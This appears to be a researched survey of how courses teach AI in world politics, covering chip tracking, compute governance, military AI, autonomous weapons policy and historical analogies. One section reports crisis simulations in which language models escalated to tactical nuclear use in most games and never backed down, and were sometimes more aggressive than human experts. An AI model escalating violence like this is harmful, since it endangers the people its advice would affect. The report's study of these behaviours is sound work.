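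The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks on chips, says the checks are accurate to about 50 miles and need only a software update. That accuracy is too coarse to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, but enough to tell Malaysia from most of China. The checks don't reveal who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia would pass.

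Nvidia already has much of the technology. In December 2025 it announced software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, starting with its Blackwell generation, according to a report on LexisNexis. Installation is optional, so smugglers presumably won't install it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Reuters the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reports that tracking will be compulsory for certain foreign customers under the new rules Nvidia announced before the December 2026 hearing.

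The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring some form of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that supporters think it would help the small US export-control office, which struggles to follow shipments through many countries. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but its existing software makes Foster's account plausible.

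The bill may require less than its supporters hope, because location signals are only one of several options and another is a "periodic" inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the wording of the March committee text. In November, lawmakers were considering three chip security bills, including this one, for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

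Reporting on a chip's workload is much further from use. To show that a training run stayed below a limit, a system would have to add up work across thousands of chips and distinguish training from other tasks, without revealing the developer's data or methods. Hodgkins and colleagues listed open questions from a workshop of specialists, several in hardware security.

The objections concern trust as much as engineering. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" in the H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its products contain backdoors, and software experts told Reuters that location checks need not make a chip less secure, according to The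 Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the owner would control the tracking software and could see what it does, and that the bill prohibits kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the law as *requiring* a kill switch. It does not stop Nvidia from building one or a later Congress from demanding one. Owner control also means that an owner who has smuggled a chip can turn the software off. The loss of signal would then show that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

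A foreign government also has to consider what the United States might do with the technology later. A chip that only answers location requests is far less threatening than one that needs regular US permission to keep working. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they have a reason to choose a less capable domestic chip.

### How courses frame the subject

Stanford's October 2025 session on hardware combines compute governance with energy and the environment. Persily and colleagues define compute governance as the institutions, regulations and technical mechanisms that shape access to, and oversight of, computing resources. Only one of the session's seven readings, a 24-page RAND report on a workshop about hardware-enabled mechanisms, is mainly about governing hardware. Most of the others cover data centres, electricity and carbon emissions. Compute governance also comes up in two other sessions.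 Students read about thresholds twelve days earlier, in the lecture on US law, and study proposals for international oversight of training compute two days after the hardware session.

The pairing in the law lecture slightly favours Heim and Koessler, who respond to Hooker by name in the 2024 version of their paper and say that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. The lecture includes no reply from Hooker.

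A student group at MIT teaches compute governance as part of a programme on AI safety. In *Week 7*, participants study legal liability for harm caused by AI, then compute governance and export controls. They should be able to explain how compute can be used for visibility, allocation and enforcement, and what its strengths and limits are. The core readings include "Computing power and the governance of AI", from the research centre where several of the Sastry team worked. The overview calls compute a "uniquely promising policy lever". The reading list omits Hooker's essay and Heim and Koessler's paper, so participants have to find the case against thresholds elsewhere.

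Of the nine sampled courses, only Stanford's 2025 course on governing AI has a session on compute governance under that name. Zwetsloot's 2018 guide and Stanford's 2021 course on rivalry predate both legal thresholds. Compute governance is not a session topic in MIT's undergraduate course, Lindsay's seminar or MIT Seminar XXI, although a lecture or reading may mention it. Farrell's two courses cover chips, but mainly as a source of economic and political power. The public description of Sankaran's course does not list its sessions.

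Paci's 2026 course, which is outside the sample, shows the same division. The topics for the July session on regulation include licensing, audits and disclosure, but not compute. Compute comes up a week later as a "chokepoint" in the competition between the United States and China.

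## What do students learn about military uses of AI?

MIT's undergraduate course covers military AI in three sessions, two on AI and a later one on drones and autonomous weapons. For the AI sessions, MIT OpenCourseWare lists Lindsay's 2023 article on the institutions that military automation depends on, a study of Chinese military innovation, and a chapter of Christian Brose's book *The Kill Chain*, named for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. For the later session, students read two opposing 2013 articles, "Why Drones Work" and "Why Drones Fail". They also read a study of small drones in Ukraine, a chapter on the law of war, the US policy on autonomous weapons, and 48 pages of Scharre's *Army of None*.

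At Georgia Tech, Lindsay assigned Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot* for the meeting on future warfare and Elke Schwarz's *Death Machines* for the one on ethics. Earlier in the term, one student reviewed a history of the US Air Force's attempts to automate the fighter pilot between 1950 and 1980.

### Four uses

Militaries use a lot of AI for office work. It can forecast which spare parts a base will need, or search more drone footage than analysts could watch. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a typical administrative use, a trial of AI for classifying and declassifying documents.

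Targeting support software combines data from many sensors and suggests what to attack, and people decide whether to attack. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. AI can also help leaders decide whether to use force, for example by estimating how likely a rival is to attack.

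The same software can serve different military purposes. A program that spots vehicles in satellite images does intelligence analysis. If an artillery unit receives a list of those vehicles every few minutes, the program also supports targeting. If nobody has to approve the list before the guns fire, the whole system is arguably an autonomous weapon.

### Prediction and judgment

Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb have made one of the best-known arguments about which of these jobs AI can take over. Their joint work is on neither public reading list, but Lindsay's article on the MIT list follows the same reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) starts from the premise that machine learning makes prediction inexpensive. Prediction here means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a photograph shows a tank or whether an enemy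 will attack.

Their next premise is that a decision requires data to predict from and a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as the prediction itself. Suppose software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a truck is carrying rockets and a 10 per cent chance that it is carrying civilians. People still have to decide how much each outcome matters. If a commander counts destroying the rockets as a gain of 1 and killing the civilians as a loss of 20, the expected value of firing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and the commander should hold fire. If the loss is only 5, the expected value is +0.4, and the same prediction favours firing.

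The third premise, from economics, is that when a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, increases demand for butter. If software can assess a thousand trucks a day, an army needs to make a thousand judgments a day about what to do with them, unless one rule can settle them all in advance.

Finally, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and agreed aims are both scarce in war. Battlefield information is patchy, and the enemy tries to corrupt it. Allies, generals and politicians disagree about what they are fighting for and what they are willing to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make human judgment more important in war, though they expect the effect to vary by task, as the table shows.

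| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

If commanders can write the rules for a decision in advance, AI lets them concentrate decisions at the top. If they cannot, more decisions fall to junior soldiers, who have to understand local politics and notice when the software is wrong. An intelligent enemy will then attack people's judgment through disinformation, poisoned data or moral controversy. In *Prediction and Judgment*, a later version of this argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) expected AI-enabled conflict to bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and "chronic controversy".

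### How well has the argument held up?

The war in Ukraine casts doubt on the premise about data. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors, electronic warfare data and civilians' reports. A long war along a fairly stable front can evidently produce plenty of data for recognising vehicles.

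However, data from one war may not suit the next. Millions of images of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields would be little help in recognising ships near Taiwan. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2019) compared armies with Waymo, the self-driving car developer, which had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. An army cannot rehearse under real wartime conditions, so its AI may do well in training and fail in combat.

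The premise that machines need people around them has held up better. According to CSIS, attacking a target with one small first-person-view drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who approves the attack. But much of this work is flying and preparing the drone rather than making judgments, and CSIS expects software to replace a good deal of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would still hold after that change, since it concerns the value of judgment, not the number of soldiers.

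It is harder to establish how much autonomy armies already have. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it without any link to a person. It says Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first, narrower claim is safer, because CSIS also reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine.

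Events in the United States fit the prediction of friction and controversy. Each armed service is building its own software alongside or on top of Maven, which was supposed to connect them. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The two sides disagreed over who decides what a model may be used for.

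The AI that Goldfarb and Lindsay described in 2020 could optimise a goal but did not understand why the goal mattered. A current language model can read a commander's orders and the rules of engagement in plain English and apply them to a case that nobody foresaw. If it did this reliably, commanders could settle far more judgments in advance and junior soldiers might have fewer to make, though people would still have to choose the aims. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) is more sceptical and expects AI to improve planning and short-term forecasts but not to be dependable for judgment. Who is right depends on how reliably models can apply human values when an enemy is trying to fool them, which peacetime tests can only partly measure.

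### What Directive 3000.09 requires

MIT students read the US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a human to approve every attack, though people often say it does one or the other. It also notes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

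The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a chosen ship, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after activation. It still counts as autonomous if a person can watch it and stop it, and the directive calls this type "operator-supervised".

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set one level for all weapons. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then let the weapon select and attack individual targets. Weapons must also pass realistic tests and rigorous checks of their hardware and software, and their users need training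 and procedures.

Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons, once before full development and again before use. Exceptions include certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that either no proposed weapon had required a review or any that did had received a waiver, though later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Outsiders therefore had little evidence of how strict the review was in practice.

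The policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. No revised text appears to have been public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide, though a provisional one.

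CSIS wants the new version of the directive to cover software as well as drones and missiles. If a program picks a target and directs an ordinary drone to it without a person's approval, reviewing only the drone would miss the program that made the decision to kill. MIT's schedule has a similar gap because it places the directive with drones, seven sessions after the last class on AI.

Some members of Congress want to put limits into law so that a defence secretary could not change them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the defence bill that would require human judgment, without specifying how much, and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate Senate bill, is dated three days after the president's memorandum.

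The Pentagon's budget request for its autonomous warfare group rose from $225 million to about $54 billion. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new four-star command that would begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the Pentagon expects to ask Congress for special powers to buy equipment, but the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

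### Should states ban autonomous weapons?

The moral case for a ban is that nobody should die because of a machine's calculation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the defence bill's provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". This objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. A related worry is responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills a family, the operator did not choose the target and the programmer did not foresee the situation, so a court may struggle to hold either of them to account.

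Supporters of a ban also fear that these weapons would make war more likely. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers faces less political backlash for starting a war. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* adds that a country can lose an arms race by falling behind, and that even keeping up can leave it worse off if the competition makes everybody less safe.

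Research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who teaches the MIT course, complicates the claim about war. In his *Game of Drones*, military personnel played wargames in which some groups lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft in otherwise similar circumstances. Players retaliated with more restraint after losing a drone. Losing a crewed aircraft can also lead to a large rescue operation. After Iran's defences shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

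*The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) reports on a 2026 talk in which Lin-Greenberg called this restraint the escalation control effect and contrasted it with a moral hazard effect. Because losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot, leaders may send drones on missions they would never give to a pilot. Together, the two effects could lead to more clashes, each less likely to turn into a war. The findings concern drones that people control remotely. An autonomous weapon might attack when no leader intended it to, and the other side could not easily tell whether the attack was intended.

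Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that machines don't panic or take revenge, and may eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than frightened people do. Some defences also have to be automatic, because a missile can reach a ship before its crew has time to approve each shot. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so an army that kept a person in control throughout would lose many of its drones.

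A government may also worry that its rivals would ignore a ban. In the slides *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, Scharre (2018) quoted Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify too, since a legal weapon and an illegal one might differ only by a software update.

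The strength of these arguments depends on the scope of the ban. There is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The need for automatic defences is a good reason to allow weapons that shoot down missiles but a poor reason to allow machines that hunt people, and the moral argument is much stronger against weapons aimed at people. A narrower ban, on weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, would avoid several of the objections, but it would still be hard to verify. It also would not solve the problem of jamming, because many of the drones in Ukraine attack soldiers.

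A rule that keeps a person in charge can also leave that person with little real control. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* warns that growing autonomy in weapons affects how people make decisions in war. An officer with twenty seconds to approve each target on a screen may formally control the weapon but do little more than press a button.

### Advice on whether to go to war

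Most debate about military AI concerns how armies fight. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a collection of 13 articles on the earlier decision of whether to fight. They expect AI to affect that decision in two ways. An automated defence could respond to an attack, for example in cyberspace, and start a war before any leader decided to. Or software could give leaders forecasts and recommendations, leaving the final decision to them.

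Erskine and Miller call greater use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge that their account is speculative. Their evidence is mostly indirect. AI already helps collect and analyse intelligence, and companies have reportedly tested systems that predict attacks. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made agreements to bring their models into US defence work.

One danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. In 2003, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries supervised a highly automated system and still failed to prevent two friendly-fire incidents. Scharre also described an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after somebody had told them it was broken.

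Warnings of surprise attack are especially easy to trust too much because such attacks are rare. Suppose one happens on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of peaceful days. Over 10,000 days it would give about 100 false alarms and, very probably, one correct warning. A leader who knew only that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might go to war over an alarm that had about a 1 per cent chance of being right. In reality, nobody could measure the system's accuracy well, since there have been so few surprise attacks to test it on.

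Leaders also change their minds. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets shot one down, they chose not to attack. An automated system would have carried out the original decision.

In Erskine and Miller's collection, Vold and Renic disagree about whether AI advice would make leaders wiser. Vold thinks it could help tired and emotional people see their options and choose between them. Renic fears that leaders who rely on it will lose the moral and political wisdom that such decisions need. They could both be right, since the effect may differ between leaders, or the advice may help a leader at first and weaken their judgment over years of use.

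Deeks imagines autonomous underwater vehicles starting a war by mistake, partly because one of them fails to recognise a warning shot. Logan is concerned with how inquiries later decide who was responsible for going to war. They use the minutes and memos that governments usually keep of their debates, but if an opaque system shaped the decision, there may be no such record of the reasons for it.

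Erskine and Miller also warn that people mistake language models for thinking beings, and write that the models merely predict the next symbol. That description fits the first stage of training better than it fits the abilities of current models, many of which now work through long problems step by step. But the warning about trust does not depend on that description, since people may find it even harder to question a wrong answer from a system that usually reasons well.

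### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models would act as decision-makers. Kenneth Payne, whose book *I, Warbot* Lindsay assigned, published one such experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

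The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use on or near the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

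Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer versions have since replaced the models. The models may also have detected that the scenario was a game in which nobody could die. The largest weakness is the lack of a human comparison, since people playing the same game might also have used nuclear weapons often.

*Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on the model and how the researchers set up the task. When a model simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that the advisers were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

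The two experiments give good reason to test a language model before using it as a stand-in for a human opponent or a cabinet. They are weaker evidence about how a model would perform as an adviser, because leaders can reject advice and neither experiment measured how often real leaders would.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Governments have said repeatedly that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI could still affect that decision by making nuclear forces easier to find. Countries usually protect some of their missiles from surprise attack by putting them on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, which helps maintain deterrence. Software that compares satellite images, radar and other signals quickly enough could track the trucks, and better ocean sensors could track the submarines.

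Small improvements in tracking can greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying all of a country's mobile launchers. Suppose the country has 20 launchers, and the attacker must destroy every one to avoid retaliation. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, one good decoy design might fool the software and save many launchers at once, or one flaw in the defender's radio procedures might reveal them all.

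Few leaders would risk a city even on odds of 82 per cent, and Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make nuclear forces that vulnerable in the foreseeable future. But a government that only fears its missiles are vulnerable might still build more of them, keep them ready to launch within minutes, or allow local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each step makes an attack less likely to succeed but increases the risk of accidental war. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose its missiles would also have a reason to use them first.

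AI could also reduce the danger. Better early warning would make a surprise attack harder, and a country hiding its launchers can use AI to design decoys and plan the launchers' movements. The main weakness of early warning is false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. A more sophisticated system might be right more often, but an officer in Petrov's position could then have less reason to doubt it.

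The security dilemma makes restraint difficult because a military has good non-nuclear reasons to look for missile launchers. Lindsay's students read about China's strategy in Fiona Cunningham's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, which covers Chinese cyber, space and conventional missile forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American software that searched for DF-26 launchers to protect aircraft carriers would also find part of China's nuclear force, and China could not be sure that this was unintended.

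## Which historical precedents do courses use, and what can be learned from them?

AI's history is too short to settle most questions about its effect on world politics, so instructors also teach the history of other technologies. Three of the sampled courses do this at length. Zwetsloot's guide has a section on technological analogies, MIT's undergraduate course studies two older inventions, and the second lecture of Stanford's course on governing AI covers how governments handled earlier technologies.

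| Precedent | Course | What it is meant to teach |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity | Zwetsloot | How a technology emerges and changes a whole economy |
| Nuclear technology | Zwetsloot | How states react to a transformative invention, and why agreements on AI may be harder to verify |
| Cyber operations | Zwetsloot | How to govern digital technology when companies and states both matter |
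| Biotechnology | Zwetsloot | How to govern something that is fairly easy to develop and use |
| Dynamite | MIT | How an openly sold invention reaches violent groups |
| Stealth aircraft | MIT | How a state manages a secret advantage |
| Nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet | Stanford, 2025 | How a technology's physical and technical features shape its oversight |

For dynamite and stealth, MIT OpenCourseWare gives only session titles and readings, so the purposes listed in those two rows are inferences. MIT also teaches cyber warfare and biotechnology, but as current technologies rather than historical precedents. Sankaran's Texas course adds CoCom's Cold War export controls.

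Zwetsloot advised students to compare particular strategic problems rather than whole technologies. A claim that one use of AI is as hard to verify as biological research is more useful than "AI is like electricity", which is too vague to test, because a student can look for evidence of the specific claim. Zwetsloot also warned that people sometimes choose a comparison for political effect, and cited an article that called AI the next space race.

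### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom. The United States had a working bomb about six and a half years later. Stanford's lecture lists *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) as supplementary reading. Ord treats the bomb's development as a natural experiment because the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all tried to build a bomb during the war.

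For its first three years, a small committee ran the American atomic bomb programme with little money, and the committee's head filed away a British report showing that a bomb was practical. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. Once the government made a major commitment in September 1942, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4 per cent of national income. German scientists had wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

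Ord's main lesson for AI concerns secrecy. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the scientific journals. Soviet spies then collected perhaps 10,000 typed pages, which probably saved their country one or two years. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked within two months to two years, despite wartime security. An AI developer that plans to leave safety until just before it finishes a powerful system may therefore have no time for it, because its rivals are too close behind. Ord concludes that developers have to do safety research alongside the rest of the work.

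This lesson depends on how quickly a rival can use what it steals. The Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but did not test one until 1949, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors. A rival that steals ideas about AI may likewise lack the chips to use them. But a rival that steals a finished model skips most of the work, whereas Soviet spies could not have stolen a working bomb. Ord also considers the objection that Soviet spying relied on unusually many communist sympathisers in the West, but expects espionage to remain effective without them. Starting safety work early is sound advice in either case, since it does little harm if the lead turns out to be long.

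The project also shows the danger of misjudging a rival. Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, but the German programme lost priority in 1942 and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later regretted it because Germany had failed to build a bomb. Britain and the United States did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until late in the war. Ord thinks that racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew, although signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Americans today know much more about Chinese AI than they knew about the German bomb programme, because Chinese companies publish many of their models, but they know less about what the Chinese government intends.

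In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The team calculated that it could not happen, but because of wartime secrecy no outsider checked the work. Ord compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. AI developers also judge the dangers of their own products while competing with others. They are worse off than the physicists in one respect, because they have no well-tested equations that predict how a new model will behave.

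### Dynamite

In the 1860s nitroglycerine, a powerful explosive, often killed the people who handled it. In 1867 Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, which was nitroglycerine soaked into an absorbent earth and was safe enough to carry in sticks. Mining companies and railway builders bought huge quantities of it, and revolutionaries soon obtained it too. In 1880 a Russian radical working as a carpenter in the Winter Palace killed eleven people with dynamite he had smuggled in, but the tsar survived. Between 1881 and 1885 Irish republicans bombed London targets including the Underground, the Tower and the House of Commons.

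MIT students read 65 pages of Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2019), which argues that technologies spread to violent groups when they are cheap, portable, easy to use and openly available. Manuals and newspapers helped bombs spread by explaining how to make and use them. The lesson for AI is that inventors who sell a technology to everyone cannot choose who uses it.

The comparison with dynamite fits AI models that anyone can download better than models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can refuse a customer. Even for downloadable models, the comparison fails in two ways, one of which makes AI harder to control than dynamite and the other easier. Governments eventually limited the misuse of explosives by licensing factories, shops and storage, but they cannot license every copy of a file. But dynamite is itself a weapon, while a model usually helps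 a person make or do something else. A would-be poisoner who gets advice from a model still needs chemicals, and the police can watch the people who sell them.

MIT's next session covers the opposite case. The United States developed aircraft that radar could hardly detect in the 1970s, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced the breakthrough in 1980, but the air force hid its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, until 1988. One reading, by Brendan Green and Austin Long, explains the choice between concealing and revealing such a capability. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anybody, but revealing it gives rivals time to find a countermeasure. The choice would be harder for a government with a secret AI tool for breaking into networks, because an enemy that learned which flaw the tool exploits might repair it within days, whereas redesigning a country's radars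 takes years.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified microbe could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Paul Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should continue under restrictions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these restrictions into rules for the researchers it funded.

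Two of the texts that Persily and colleagues assign draw different lessons from Asilomar. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) presents it as a success of the scientific community, which paused, reached a consensus and designed guidelines that let research proceed safely. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser call the scientists' self-policing a small part of a longer process. On the evening that the NIH announced its rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week throughout the autumn, and the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. The final ordinance of February 1977 went further than the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections.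 Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's version is more convincing about why the public trusted the research, but it doesn't explain why scientists obeyed the original pause. They probably did so because the field was small, its leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on the same public funder. Few companies stood to lose money from a delay. AI development today has almost none of these features. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but the leading companies did not stop.

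The model has weakened in biology too. Vermeer writes that in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, despite Chinese regulations and scientists' public warnings. Other researchers knew about the work but did not stop it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Some scientists then proposed a worldwide moratorium on such births, but other leading scientists opposed it. Asilomar had dealt mainly with laboratory safety, on which the participants could agree, whereas this dispute was also about ethics.

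### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks have so far been less dramatic than the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that American officials warned of for years, a sudden attack that would shut down power grids and transport. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world, partly by using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, paralysed the shipping company Maersk and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion.

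Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, in one of MIT's readings on cyber warfare, found that cyberattacks during the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine had little visible effect on the battlefield. The history suggests that a new digital weapon may change spying and sabotage more than it changes war, and that its makers may lose control of it.

Zwetsloot thought cyber a close match for AI because both are digital and involve similar actors. The lesson about losing control carries over well, since thieves can copy a model just as they copied the stolen tool. The reassuring part of the lesson, that destructive attacks have been rare, may not carry over as well. One reason they have been rare is the preparation they require. Stuxnet's makers, for example, needed detailed knowledge of the equipment in one Iranian plant. AI that can find flaws and adapt an attack to each target would remove much of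 that work, though it could also help defenders repair their systems first.

Cyber is also an odd precedent because experts have relied on comparisons to understand it. Zwetsloot's guide lists a book that explains cyber conflict through fourteen analogies, and Jordan Branch's 2021 article, which MIT assigns, examines the common metaphor of cyberspace as a place. People who think of computer networks as territory may expect the armed forces to defend them, while people who think of an attack as an infection may look to something closer to a health service. The choice of comparison can therefore determine who gets money and authority before anyone has weighed the alternatives.

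### How to judge an analogy

The best-known warning about historical comparisons comes from the Vietnam War. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which Zwetsloot recommends, uses official records and interviews to study how US leaders reasoned about President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decision to send combat troops to South Vietnam. Their most influential comparison was with Korea in 1950, when a communist north invaded the south and American troops saved it. The comparison also affected how they fought. Because China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, Johnson's advisers preferred gradual bombing and a limited number of troops to an invasion of North Vietnam.

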